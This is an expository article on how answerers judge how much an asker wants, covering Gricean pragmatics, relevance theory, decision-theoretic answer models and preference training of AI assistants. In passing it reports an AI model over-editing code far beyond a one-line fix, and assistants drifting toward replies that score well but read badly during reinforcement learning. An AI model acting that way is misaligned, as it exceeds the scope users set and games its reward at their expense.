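# Judging how much an asker wants and training AI assistants to give proportionate answers

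## What it means for an answer to fit a request

People who ask a question rarely say how much of an answer they want, so whoever answers has to judge the amount and may give too much or too little. This is an old problem in conversation and in library and web search. It has become a practical problem for developers of AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that reply to requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, act on them by editing files or booking travel.

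The answer that fits the question "At what temperature does water boil?" depends on who is asking and why. A ten-year-old filling in a worksheet needs "100 °C". A cook who has just moved to La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, and can't get beans to soften needs "about 88 °C where you are, so use a pressure cooker or allow much more time". A laboratory technician checking a thermometer needs "99.97 °C at the standard pressure of 1013.25 hPa, and roughly 0.28 °C more or less for every 10 hPa above or below that". The technician's answer would only puzzle the child, and the answer that earns the child full marks is wrong at the cook's altitude.

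The *scope* of a request is how much content, detail or action the asker wants, whether or not they say so. A *proportionate answer* gives what the asker needs for their purpose and little more, though this may well go beyond the literal question. An answer that goes beyond the literal question is called *overinformative*, whether or not the addition helps. The reply to the cook, who asked for a temperature and got advice about a pressure cooker, is overinformative in this sense, even though the advice helps a great deal.

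### Information, detail, words and actions

People who complain that an answer is "too long" tend to conflate four quantities that can vary separately. The information an asker needs is a set of facts, which for the cook are the local boiling point and what it means for cooking beans. The level of detail is how precisely the answer states each fact, so "100 °C" and "99.97 °C" give the same fact with different precision. The number of words is a property of the text alone. The actions taken are the changes the assistant makes outside the conversation.

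Words are the easiest of these to count and the least informative. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, gives an example in which a user asks for a list of all the weeks between 27 November 2023 and 4 May 2024. The right reply is 23 lines long, and OpenAI marks a much shorter reply that gives only the number of weeks as a violation. Brevity also doesn't indicate quality in other respects. Under the verbosity grading instructions in *SAGE* (2025), a system that simulates users to test assistants, a reply can count as succinct even if it is wrong.

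The gap between how much an assistant does and how much it writes is widest in programming. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) describe a function with an off-by-one error (a boundary set one step too far or too near) that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions and resampling of the data. Its version and the one-line fix pass the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues use the term *over-editing* for a working repair that changes more code than the minimal fix requires. An assistant might report such an edit in one short sentence, and its reply would then be concise by word count.

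Telling someone about a problem has different consequences from fixing it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the character and conduct it intends for its Claude models, asks Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was given, but not necessarily to fix them. The reader can skip a sentence about a second bug, but someone has to review a second fix and perhaps undo it. Some actions, such as deleting old email, are irreversible. For that reason, OpenAI asks that the assistant and user share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval.

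### Excess and omission

An answer can miss the scope of a request in two ways. *Excess* is material the asker did not need. *Omission* is needed material that the answer leaves out. If $N$ is the set of things the asker needs and $A$ the set of things the answer supplies, then

$$\text{excess} = A \setminus N, \qquad \text{omission} = N \setminus A,$$

that is, whatever is in the answer but not in the need, and whatever is in the need but not in the answer. A proportionate answer keeps both small.

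Suppose a traveller asks a station clerk, "When is the last train to Leeds?" on a night when a bus is replacing that train because of engineering works. The clerk could reply, "At 23:14, but it's a bus tonight, leaving from the front entrance," or "At 23:14, which is later than the last train ran before May." Both replies are twelve words long, but only the first tells the traveller everything they need and nothing more. The second includes a fact they don't need and leaves out the bus, so a traveller who relies on it will wait on an empty platform. Shortening it to "At 23:14" removes the unneeded fact but still leaves out the bus, so an instruction to be brief fixes at most one of the reply's two faults.

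Length can still signal a likely problem. The training method in *ACE-RL* (2025) involves predicting an acceptable range of lengths for each request, on the reasoning that a reply outside it is probably incomplete or padded. But the bounds of that range are multiples of 100 words, and both of the clerk's replies are under 100 words, so the range can't separate them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer measure, the *minimal sufficient answer*, defined as the shortest response that is still correct, clear and sufficient. It detects only excess length, so a tester has to check for omissions separately.

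Whether a detail is needed or excessive is often a matter of judgment, and explanations are the usual borderline case. By OpenAI's standard, an assistant goes wrong if it opens with France's history and cuisine when asked for the country's capital. It also goes wrong if it replies only "probably about 100" when asked how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, because the asker cannot judge that estimate without the assumptions behind it. *AgentHabit* (2026), which describes how AI agents behave on everyday tasks, applies a similar standard in its grading scale, under which an explanation that supports the answer is overreach only if it materially broadens or displaces that answer.

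The two failures also do different amounts of harm, and the difference depends on the request. The traveller loses two seconds to the remark about May and a night's sleep to the missing bus. For someone with a pan on fire, a full page on kitchen safety may be worse than one incomplete line, because the instruction that matters is somewhere in the middle and they have no time to search for it.

### The clues an answerer has

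An answerer cannot see $N$ directly and can only infer it from the wording of the request, the earlier turns of the conversation, the asker's apparent expertise, the stakes, the medium, and any preferences the asker has stated.

The wording of a request is a good guide to how much the asker wants. "Name", "summarise" and "explain in detail" call for different amounts, and so do the names of documents. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a project on training models to write very long texts, gives instructions for estimating length that allow more for a thesis than for a blog post, add more for several sub-topics, and keep to any length stated in the request. But Askell and colleagues want requests read "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, while a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably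 does not want its content rewritten.

An answer needs to say less when earlier turns have covered some of the material. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how to build a custom text renderer in Python, gets an answer that begins with installing a library, and then asks for an example. Repeating the installation steps would be unnecessary, though someone who hadn't seen the first answer might need them.

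An asker's vocabulary and history both give clues to their expertise. *CoPA* (2026), a benchmark for personalised question answering, uses a user's past questions to look for signs of prior knowledge and tolerance for complexity. Guesses about expertise can be too high or too low. *DRACULA* (2026), which classifies users' objections to the steps that AI research agents propose, puts assuming too much background and assuming too little in one category, exceeding the needed scope. That category seems right for an answer that assumes too little, since it explains what the asker already knows, but wrong for one that assumes too much, since it omits steps the asker cannot fill in.

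Leaving something out matters more when the stakes are high. Someone who asks whether two medicines mix should be told about a dangerous dose even if they didn't ask about it, but unrequested warnings in an answer about pasta are padding. When an assistant can take actions and the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants it to lean towards caution and keep the expected irreversible harm low.

The medium matters because it determines who or what receives the answer. OpenAI gives the example of a request to add type annotations (labels saying what kind of value each variable holds) to a short function that contains a bug. If another program will use the output, the assistant should return the annotated code, bug included, without comment. If a person is asking in a chat, it should return the same code and mention the bug. Listeners cannot skim a spoken answer. In OpenAI's view, a user who asks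 by voice what to consider when planning a thirtieth birthday party should get a sentence or two of overview and an offer to go on, because a long list would overload them.

Stated preferences are the most direct clue to how much an asker wants. Users may give them on a settings page or in a remark such as "shorter, please" ten messages back. The rubric for conversation length in *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark of how likable users find an assistant, gives top marks for reflecting known preferences and earlier feedback, and also for adapting to how wordy the user is. Wordiness is a much weaker guide to need. A short, casual reply suits "Hey, what's up?", but other short messages, like the one from the cook in La Paz, can need a longer answer.

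These clues can conflict or be too few to show what the asker wants. An answerer may then ask a *clarifying question*, or guess and state the assumption behind the guess. The question may be trivial and the guess may lead to a serious misunderstanding, and OpenAI's guidance warns against both.

### How developers train an assistant

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). It can continue any text, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions until developers train it to do so in stages.

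Developers first train the model to imitate good replies to sample requests, written by people or other models. Along with the content of these replies, the model learns their patterns, including how much information they usually contain.

Next comes *preference training*, which uses judgments of which of several responses is better. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a rater picks one. Since raters cannot read every reply the model will ever produce, developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It gives each reply $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

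$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a rater chooses. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

The last stage is *reinforcement learning*. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its starting point, because without this penalty the assistant tends to find replies that score well but read badly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the whole approach as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preference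 models. It also covers shortcuts such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Some raters are language models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude writes example responses in line with the company's principles and ranks possible responses, and Anthropic can use both to train later versions. A language model that grades other models' responses is called a *model judge*. Developers use model judges in training, and researchers use them in tests, because they are far cheaper than people. A reward model learns its scores from past comparisons, whereas a model judge typically works from written instructions. Under the instructions in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), the judge starts from a mark of 2, for an appropriate amount of detail, and moves down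 or up only on clear evidence that the answer is too short or too long for the question, rather than on length alone.

Training an assistant on raters' comparisons does not measure what the asker needed. The rater, human or machine, compares replies to a request that someone else may have written for an unstated purpose, and the assistant learns to give the kind of reply that raters prefer. If raters favour longer replies even when the extra text adds nothing, a tendency called *length bias*, the reward model trained on their comparisons will learn that preference too.

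### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

Many current models write out a line of reasoning before they reply. According to Databricks, a company that hosts such models, these reasoning tokens are separate from the tokens of the visible answer, and some models display them while others discard them. A model may use several thousand reasoning tokens on an arithmetic puzzle and then print a single number. OpenAI gives developers a setting for reasoning effort, with levels that range from "none" to "max" depending on the model. This setting guides how much the model thinks, which is separate from how much the user has to read.

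Hidden reasoning makes the user wait and often costs them money, and it can itself be disproportionate. But the amount of reasoning does not determine whether the answer is proportionate. Excess and omission, as defined above, apply to the visible answer and the actions that go with it.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of research examine how people and assistants judge scope. Theorists of language and decision making start from assumptions about what speaker and listener want and derive how much an answer should contain, so their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Experiments on people can test whether answerers infer need by changing the asker's purpose while keeping the wording of the question fixed. Logs from search engines and chat assistants cover far more requests, made for real reasons, but researchers have to guess those reasons from what people typed and clicked.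 Ratings show which answer readers pick when they see several, though readers may not pick the one that would serve them best. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests with a scoring rule, let researchers compare assistants at a given date, provided the rule measures more than length. Training experiments come closest to establishing causes, because a developer can alter one part of the procedure and see how the replies change. The rules and settings that companies publish for their own assistants are evidence of what those companies intend, but only indirect evidence of what their models do.

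## Theories of how much an answer should say

Theorists have mostly tried to derive the right amount to say from what the asker and answerer want. The asker has some purpose, the answerer is willing to help, and both have limited time. In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher H. P. Grice set out the theory that most others start from. Later writers have revised parts of it, and some have expressed parts of it mathematically.

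### Grice's maxims of quantity

Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation* that conversation is normally a joint effort in which each party expects the other's remarks to serve a shared purpose. He called the rule behind this expectation the Cooperative Principle and broke it down into maxims about truth, relevance, manner and quantity. The maxims of quantity are "Make your contribution as informative as is required", given the current purposes of the exchange, and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Grice compared talking to mending a car together, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

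Both of Grice's maxims of quantity concern information. "Be brief" is a separate maxim, under manner, so Grice distinguished the amount of information from the number of words. The maxim to be as informative as the exchange requires can conflict with the maxim against unsupported claims when an answerer lacks good evidence for the details. Grice adds that people judge a long-winded speaker more mildly than one who says something they believe to be false.

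Because listeners assume that speakers follow the first maxim, an omission can create a false belief. Potts (2007), in *The pragmatics of questions and answers*, gives an example from an American court case. A lawyer asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that "the company had an account there for about six months". Bronston had once had a large personal account in Switzerland. His reply doesn't deny this, but a listener who assumes it is as informative as required will conclude that the company's account was the only one.

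Grice called the second maxim "disputable", since saying too much might not break the Cooperative Principle and might be "merely a waste of time". He replied that extra information can confuse people by raising side issues, and can mislead them because they assume there was some point in providing it. Another of his examples shows how this could happen. Someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The remark about prison is true of most bank employees, but it makes the listener wonder what the friend has been up to. A pharmacist who sells a packet of cough sweets and adds that they aren't known to damage the liver would have much the same effect.

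Listeners may not often search for a point in this way. *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* cites a study in which listeners faulted descriptions that said too little but seemed to infer nothing from ones that said too much. This result favours Grice's doubt over the second reply.

Grice's other reason for doubting the second maxim is that the maxim "Be relevant" might make it unnecessary. This is plausible only if relevance means more than keeping to the subject. The answer "99.97 °C at the standard pressure" is on the subject of when water boils, but it is more than a child with a worksheet needs. To exclude it, a maxim of relevance would have to take the child's purpose into account. Grice did not explain how it would do that, and said he found questions about the kinds of relevance, and how they shift during a conversation, "exceedingly difficult".

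### Relevance theory

Deirdre Wilson and Dan Sperber dropped the separate maxims and centred their account on relevance. In *Relevance Theory* (2004), they explain how relevant information is to a person by its *positive cognitive effects* and the effort needed to process it. Positive cognitive effects are worthwhile changes to the person's picture of the world, such as a true conclusion or a corrected mistake. A train that arrives one minute late changes little for a waiting passenger, while one that arrives half an hour late may change the whole day. The effort includes perceiving the information, remembering what bears on it and drawing the inferences. Other things being equal, greater positive effects make information more relevant and greater effort makes it less so.

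Wilson and Sperber illustrate this with Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken, and rings her host to ask what is for dinner. The host could truthfully say, "We are serving meat," "We are serving chicken," or "Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46." The second reply is more relevant than the first because it lets Mary conclude everything the first does, and also that the meal would make her ill. It is more relevant than the third because, although the two are logically equivalent, the third makes her do arithmetic first. Effort in this sense differs from length, since a six-word reply full of abbreviations may take more work to understand than a plain sentence of fifteen words.

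On this view, speakers lead their audience to expect that what they say is worth the effort of processing and is the most relevant thing they are able and willing to say. The audience can therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If someone says, "I've already written a third of the paper," the audience can infer that only a third is written, since a larger fraction would have been more relevant and no harder to say. The expectation doesn't depend on goodwill, because even a liar wants the audience to think a remark is worth attending to. Wilson and Sperber therefore believe they can do without the Cooperative Principle.

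Relevance theory also gives a reason for answering less precisely than one could. A person whose watch reads 3:08 will often say "ten past three". In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber argue that the rounded time is easier to process and usually has the same consequences for the hearer. Someone with a 3:30 appointment, for example, has plenty of time either way. They found that many people round even when their watches are digital and the exact time would be easier to read out.

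Under the theory, one reply is better than another if it brings more benefit for the same effort or the same benefit for less effort. But when someone is choosing how much to say, the longer reply usually brings more benefit and also takes more effort, and the theory provides no way to weigh the two against each other. Wilson and Sperber accept this. They point out that processing time and the number of conclusions may be measurable, but the strength of a conclusion and the level of attention probably are not, and they think people make such comparisons by intuition anyway.

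Psychologists can reasonably do without an absolute scale, but its absence is more of a problem for a developer who wants to train an assistant. Preference training doesn't need such a scale, because it needs only comparisons between replies. However, the raters then have to judge how much reading effort a given benefit is worth, and their judgment may differ from the asker's.

### Mention-some and mention-all answers

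Linguists who study questions approached the problem by asking what counts as a complete answer. In an influential account from the early 1980s, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof treat a question as dividing the possible situations into groups, one for each complete answer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have taken an exam and someone asks, "Who passed?" There are $2^3 = 8$ possibilities, from nobody to all three, and a complete answer singles out one of them. Linguists call this a *mention-all* answer. A school secretary printing certificates needs one, and will assume that any student it leaves out has failed.

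"Where can I buy a paper?" has a similar grammatical form, so its complete answer would list every shop in the city that sells newspapers and rule out all the others. But a visitor who asks this wants only one shop, preferably nearby. "At the station" is enough for the visitor, and is called a *mention-some* answer because it gives only some of the places that sell newspapers.

Potts gives a rough measure of how far a statement $p$ answers a question $Q$, which is to count the complete answers that it leaves open:

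$$\text{Ans}(p, Q) = \{\, q \in Q : p \cap q \neq \varnothing \,\}.$$

Each $q$ is the set of situations in which one complete answer is true, and $p \cap q \neq \varnothing$ means that $p$ is true in at least one of those situations. A count of one means that $p$ settles the question. If only the station and a hotel called the Palace might sell papers, there are four complete answers (both, neither, only the station, or only the Palace), and "At the station" leaves two of them open. By this count the question is only half settled, although the visitor now knows where to buy a paper.

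The same question can call for different kinds of answer, depending on the asker's purpose. One of Potts's examples is "Who has a light?" If the speaker wants to light a cigar, the name of one willing person nearby is enough. If the speaker wants to make sure airport security won't stop anyone in the group, the answer has to cover everyone with a lighter. Purpose also affects the level of detail. Someone who asks "Who was at the meeting?" to find out what sort of meeting it was may be satisfied with "some linguists and some computer scientists", but someone checking a list of likely attendees needs names.

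A yes-or-no question sometimes calls for more than a yes or no. Potts imagines a caller asking a hotel whether Lisa Simpson is in Room 343. Both "No" and "She checked out yesterday" settle the question, but only the second is a good reply. During a warehouse fire in Worcester, Massachusetts, an officer asked whether fire was coming up through the roof yet and was told that a lot of hot embers were blowing through. Potts remarks that answering only "no" would have been disastrous.

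These examples suggest that the answerer should consider the plan behind the question. *Why Ask?* (Hobbs and Robinson, 1979) had already proposed this, and one of the kinds of indirect answer it distinguishes serves the asker's higher goals. It is harder to decide how far beyond the question to go. *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers* (Benz, 2004) describes someone in Berlin who wants the next train to Potsdam and asks where to buy a ticket. A helper could name a shop, lead the way to one, hand over a ticket, or mention that there are no inspectors on the trains today. Each response serves a goal one step further from the question, and Benz treats the later ones as worse answers, if they are answers at all. An AI assistant that can make purchases could easily go too far by buying a ticket for someone who only wanted to know where the machine was.

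### Answers as help with a decision

Robert van Rooij (spelled van Rooy in his early papers), a philosopher of language, proposed that people ask questions to resolve *decision problems*. A decision problem is the choice the asker is trying to make, including the options and what each is worth to the asker. In *Questioning to Resolve Decision Problems*, van Rooy (2003) argues that whether an answer is complete depends on context, specifically on the asker's decision problem. The visitor is choosing where to walk, so one shop is enough. The secretary is deciding for each student whether to print a certificate, so the answer has to cover every student. In *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, van Rooy says that this approach can resolve the apparent ambiguity between mention-some and mention-all readings.

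To measure how useful an answer is, van Rooij borrowed from statistical decision theory. Let $w$ be a possible state of the world, $a$ an action, $U(w,a)$ what the action is worth in that state, and $P(w \mid s)$ the probability the asker gives to $w$ after hearing a statement $s$. The expected utility of an action is then

$$EU(a \mid s) = \sum_w P(w \mid s)\, U(w,a),$$

which is the average worth of the action, weighted by how likely each state is. Van Rooij first measured a statement by how much the asker gains from changing plans because of it, and later by how much it raises the expected utility of the best action:

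$$V_1(s) = \max_a EU(a \mid s) - EU(a^* \mid s), \qquad V_2(s) = \max_a EU(a \mid s) - \max_a EU(a).$$

In these formulas $a^*$ is the action the asker would have taken without an answer, and $EU(a)$ is the expected utility before hearing one.

Benz found counterexamples to both measures. Suppose someone wants an Italian newspaper and believes that the station has one with probability 2/3 and the Palace with probability 1/3. A successful trip is worth 1 and a wasted one 0. If the two probabilities are independent, the measures have the following values. The last column gives the chance of success that a truthful expert would assign knowing only what the answer states.

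| Answer | $V_1$: gain from changing plans | $V_2$: rise in hopes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At the station" | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| "At the Palace" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| "At both" | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| "Not at the station" | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

"At the station" is worthless by the first measure, because the asker was going there anyway. "Not at the station" has negative value by the second, even though it spares the asker a wasted trip. Benz shows that counting any change in the asker's hopes, up or down, as useful also fails. Suppose the expert knows that the Palace has received British newspapers but no Italian ones, and says only that it has received foreign newspapers. The statement is true, but it greatly raises the asker's hopes of finding an Italian newspaper at the Palace and sends them to the wrong place.

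The mistake, in Benz's view, was to use a theory about one person learning from experiments, in which nature supplies the results without trying to help. A conversation has two people in it, and the expert's knowledge matters. Benz therefore works backwards from the asker's final choice. In simplified notation, the value of a statement is

$$EU_E(s) = \sum_w P_E(w)\, U(w, a_s),$$

where $P_E(w)$ is the probability that the expert gives to state $w$, and $a_s$ is the action the asker will take after hearing $s$. The expert should choose, from the statements they believe to be true, one with the highest value. The remark about foreign newspapers now scores badly, since the expert knows what the asker will find at the Palace.

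This explains well why an answer can leave things out. If both the station and the Palace have the paper, the answer can omit the Palace, because "At the station" already guarantees that the asker will find a copy. But "At both" guarantees it too, as does a full list of which shops have the paper and which don't, so all three answers score 1. Benz needs another principle, such as Grice's maxims of manner, to prefer the shorter ones.

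An asker who could read without effort and interpreted every statement correctly would never be worse off for hearing an additional truth, since they could ignore it. Any argument against saying too much therefore has to rest on the effort of reading the extra material or on the wrong conclusions people draw from it. Grice covers both in his remarks about wasted time and misled hearers.

Benz also leaves open how the answerer finds out $U$. It seems obvious in the newspaper example, but less so when someone asks, "Does Bob's Market sell turnips?" Stevens describes the likely question behind this one in *Preferred outcomes & implicit questioning strategies* as "Where can I get some turnips?", which the answerer has to infer.

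### The model of Hawkins and colleagues

Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions* (yes-or-no questions), turn this inference into a calculation. Their model uses the Rational Speech Act framework, in which speakers and listeners use probabilities to reason about each other. In their main example, a bar has iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" The literal answer is "No", but a good bartender would mention the iced coffee and probably not the Chardonnay.

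Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) give the equations in *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*. The starting point is an imaginary *literal respondent*, $R_0$, who answers truthfully and takes no account of why anyone is asking:

$$R_0(r \mid w, q) \propto \mathbf{1}\big[\, r \in T(w,q) \,\big].$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r$ is a reply and $w$ is the state of the world, in this case what the bar has in stock. $T(w,q)$ is the set of literal answers to $q$ that are true in $w$. The literal answers to the iced tea question are "yes" and "no". The bracketed term is 1 if $r$ is in this set of true answers and 0 otherwise. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so all the replies in the set are equally likely.

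The asker has a decision problem, $D = \langle W, A, U, \pi_Q \rangle$. It consists of the possible states of the world $W$, the available actions $A$, the utility function $U(w,a)$, and the asker's beliefs $\pi_Q$ about which state is the actual one. Its value is what the asker can expect to get by acting on those beliefs:

$$V(D) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma_D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi_Q}\big[\, U(w,a) \,\big] \Big].$$

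The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average weighted by probability, and $\sigma_D$ is the asker's way of choosing actions, which favours those with higher expected utility.

The asker then picks a question that will help with this choice, on the assumption that the literal respondent will answer it:

$$Q(q \mid D) = \underset{\alpha_Q}{\text{SM}}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi_Q}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R_0(\cdot \mid w,q)}\big[\, V(D^{\mid r,q}) - C(r) \,\big] \Big] - C(q) \Big).$$

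$D^{\mid r,q}$ is the same decision problem after the asker has heard reply $r$ to question $q$ and revised their beliefs. $C(r)$ and $C(q)$ are the costs of producing the reply and the question. SM stands for *softmax*, which gives each option a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha \times \text{score}}$. The larger $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the asker picks the best question.

The *pragmatic respondent*, $R_1$, hears the question and works back to the decision problem that probably lies behind it:

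$$\pi_{R_1}(D \mid q) \propto Q(q \mid D)\, \pi_{R_1}(D).$$

This is Bayes' rule, where $\pi_{R_1}(D)$ is how likely the respondent thought each decision problem was before hearing the question, and $Q(q \mid D)$ is how likely an asker with that problem would be to ask this question. A customer who wanted soda would have done better to ask for soda, so someone who asks for iced tea probably wants iced tea.

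A respondent can also learn from the questions an asker chose not to ask. *Why do you ask?*, by Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, describes a guessing game from an earlier version of the model in which players can ask "dalmatian?" or "dog?" but not "poodle?". A player who wanted the dalmatian would have asked for it by name, so a respondent who hears "dog?" should point to the poodle.

In the last step, the respondent weighs informativeness, usefulness and cost:

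$$R_1(r \mid q) = \underset{\alpha_R}{\text{SM}}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi_{R_1}(\cdot \mid q)}\Big[ (1-\beta)\big(-\text{KL}(\pi_Q^{\mid r,q} \,\|\, \pi_{R_1}^W)\big) + \beta\, V(D^{\mid r,q}) - C(r) \Big] \Big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares what the asker believes after the reply, $\pi_Q^{\mid r,q}$, with what the respondent believes about the world, $\pi_{R_1}^W$. The minus sign rewards replies that bring the two closer together, whether or not the information is useful to the asker. $V(D^{\mid r,q})$ rewards replies that lead to a better choice. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, balances these two aims, and $C(r)$ penalizes long replies. The formula averages over $D$ because the respondent remains unsure what the asker wants.

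Linglib, an online library that restates linguistic theories as formal code, has a simplified numerical version of the bar example. Utilities range from 0 to 10, and the customer is five times as likely to want iced tea as any one of the other drinks. The model sets $\beta$ at 0.96 and subtracts 0.96 for every drink the reply mentions. These figures give the following scores.

| Reply | Expected usefulness | Drinks mentioned | Overall score |
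|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 3.40 | 0 | 3.18 |
| "No, but we have iced coffee" | 5.56 | 1 | 4.32 |
| "No, but we have soda" | 4.24 | 1 | 3.05 |
| "No, but we have Chardonnay" | 3.31 | 1 | 2.17 |
| "No, but we have" all three | 7.13 | 3 | 3.97 |

The full list is the most useful reply because it serves every customer the bartender might be facing. In the simplified model, it ranks second to the iced coffee reply only because of the penalty for its length. In the full model, which has more possible replies and computes the customer's likely wishes instead of assuming them, the respondent gives the full list less than 1% of the time.

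### A worked example

The central inference is easier to follow with two askers and two replies. Suppose a museum gets the message "Are you open today?" The sender may want to go today, or may want to choose a day this week, and beforehand the museum thinks these equally likely. Someone who wants to go today would word the question this way with probability 0.8, and someone choosing a day would do so with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the sender wants to go today is

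$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

The museum can send a short reply, "Yes, until six," or the timetable for the week. The short reply is worth 10 to someone who wants to go today and 4 to someone choosing a day. The timetable is worth 7 to either of them, after subtracting the cost of reading it. These figures already combine usefulness with cost, and to keep things simple they leave out the separate reward for informativeness. The expected values are

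$$\text{short reply: } 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8, \qquad \text{timetable: } 7,$$

so the museum should send the short reply.

Now suppose the message is "What are your hours?", which someone choosing a day uses with probability 0.8 and someone who wants to go today uses with probability 0.2. The short reply is then worth $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$, so the timetable, still worth 7, is the better answer.

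The museum, the two replies and their value to each asker are the same in both cases, so the wording alone determines which reply is better. This works because people with different plans tend to ask in different words. If the museum ignored the wording and kept its initial 50–50 guess, the short reply would be worth exactly 7, the same as the long one. If everyone asked "Are you open today?" whatever their plans, the museum would learn nothing about those plans from the question. It would then have to rely on other clues or ask the sender, though this calculation doesn't include the option of asking.

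Under the softmax, a respondent doesn't always choose the better reply. That reply leads by 1.8 points in both cases, so a respondent would choose it about 86% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\alpha = 3$.

### Where the utilities come from

The numbers in the museum example are invented, and a critic could say that the theory's results only reflect the numbers its user chooses. Benz counts success as 1 and failure as 0, which is reasonable for buying a newspaper. Hawkins and colleagues collected utilities in a web experiment, where 453 participants rated from 0 to 100 how happy someone who wanted one thing would be to get another. For someone who wanted iced tea, the average rating was about 57 for iced coffee and 24 for Chardonnay.

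An assistant can't commission a survey for each request, but a language model may be able to supply the ratings. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's. That removes much of the practical difficulty for drinks and other familiar goods, but it helps less when the goals themselves are unknown. The model could generate plausible goals behind a question, but they were closer to the item in the question than people's suggestions were, and they were less likely to include social reasons, such as getting the item for a friend. Ratings of how happy a person would be with an answer are also a poor guide to needs that the person doesn't know about. A traveller who asks about the last train would probably be happy with "At 23:14" if they didn't know that the train wasn't running.

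One reply is that the exact numbers often don't matter. In the museum's first case, the short reply remains the better one as long as it is worth more than −5 to the person choosing a day, so the figure of 4 could be badly wrong without changing the choice. A large enough loss would change it, however. If that person lives two hours away, assumes from "Yes, until six" that the museum is open every day and comes on a Monday to find it closed, the short reply might be worth −20 to them. Its expected value would then be $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$, and the museum should send the timetable even though four out of five senders don't need it. Rough utilities are therefore good enough for everyday questions, and refining them is most useful for requests where an omission could do serious harm.

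The weights are a more serious problem for the theory than the utilities. Hawkins and colleagues chose $\beta$ to fit the answers that people gave, and according to Linglib, the best value was 0.96 in the iced tea study but 0.29 in a study that put the same question in different contexts. The first value puts almost all the weight on the asker's decision, and the second puts most of it on giving an accurate picture of the world. The theory doesn't predict the weight for a new kind of question. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (2026) argues more broadly that it isn't clear which notion of utility best explains how people communicate, and compares several measures with people's own judgments of what is useful. People may really care about different things in different settings, but then the equations describe a range of possible respondents, and someone building an assistant still has to choose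 among them.

### Talk and text

These theories mainly concern speech, but assistants mostly write, and readers can skim. Grice noticed that different kinds of exchange might need different treatment. He considered grounding the maxims in something like a contract between the speakers, but thought this did not fit quarrelling or letter writing.

The model's cost term also changes meaning when the respondent is a machine. Hawkins and colleagues treat $C(r)$ as the speaker's cost of producing a reply. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that people's costs of producing and understanding language may have no clear counterpart in language models, and they set utterance costs to zero in their simulations. The cost that matters to someone using an assistant is the effort of reading, so a designer would have to use $C(r)$ to represent that instead.

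The case against including extra information is much weaker if readers can skim it easily enough. In Linglib's version of the bar example, the iced coffee reply scores higher than the full list because there is a penalty of 0.96 for each drink mentioned. Once the penalty falls below about 0.78, the full list scores higher. A customer reading a menu on a phone can skip "Chardonnay" at a glance, so it may well be right for a bartender to mention only the iced coffee and for a website to show all three drinks.

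The museum could also write "Yes, until six" on the first line and put the timetable underneath. Someone who wants to go today stops after the first line and still gets 10. Someone choosing a day reads on and gets a little less than from the timetable alone, say 6.5. This two-part reply is worth 9.3 in answer to "Are you open today?" and 7.2 in answer to "What are your hours?", so it beats both simple replies with either wording.

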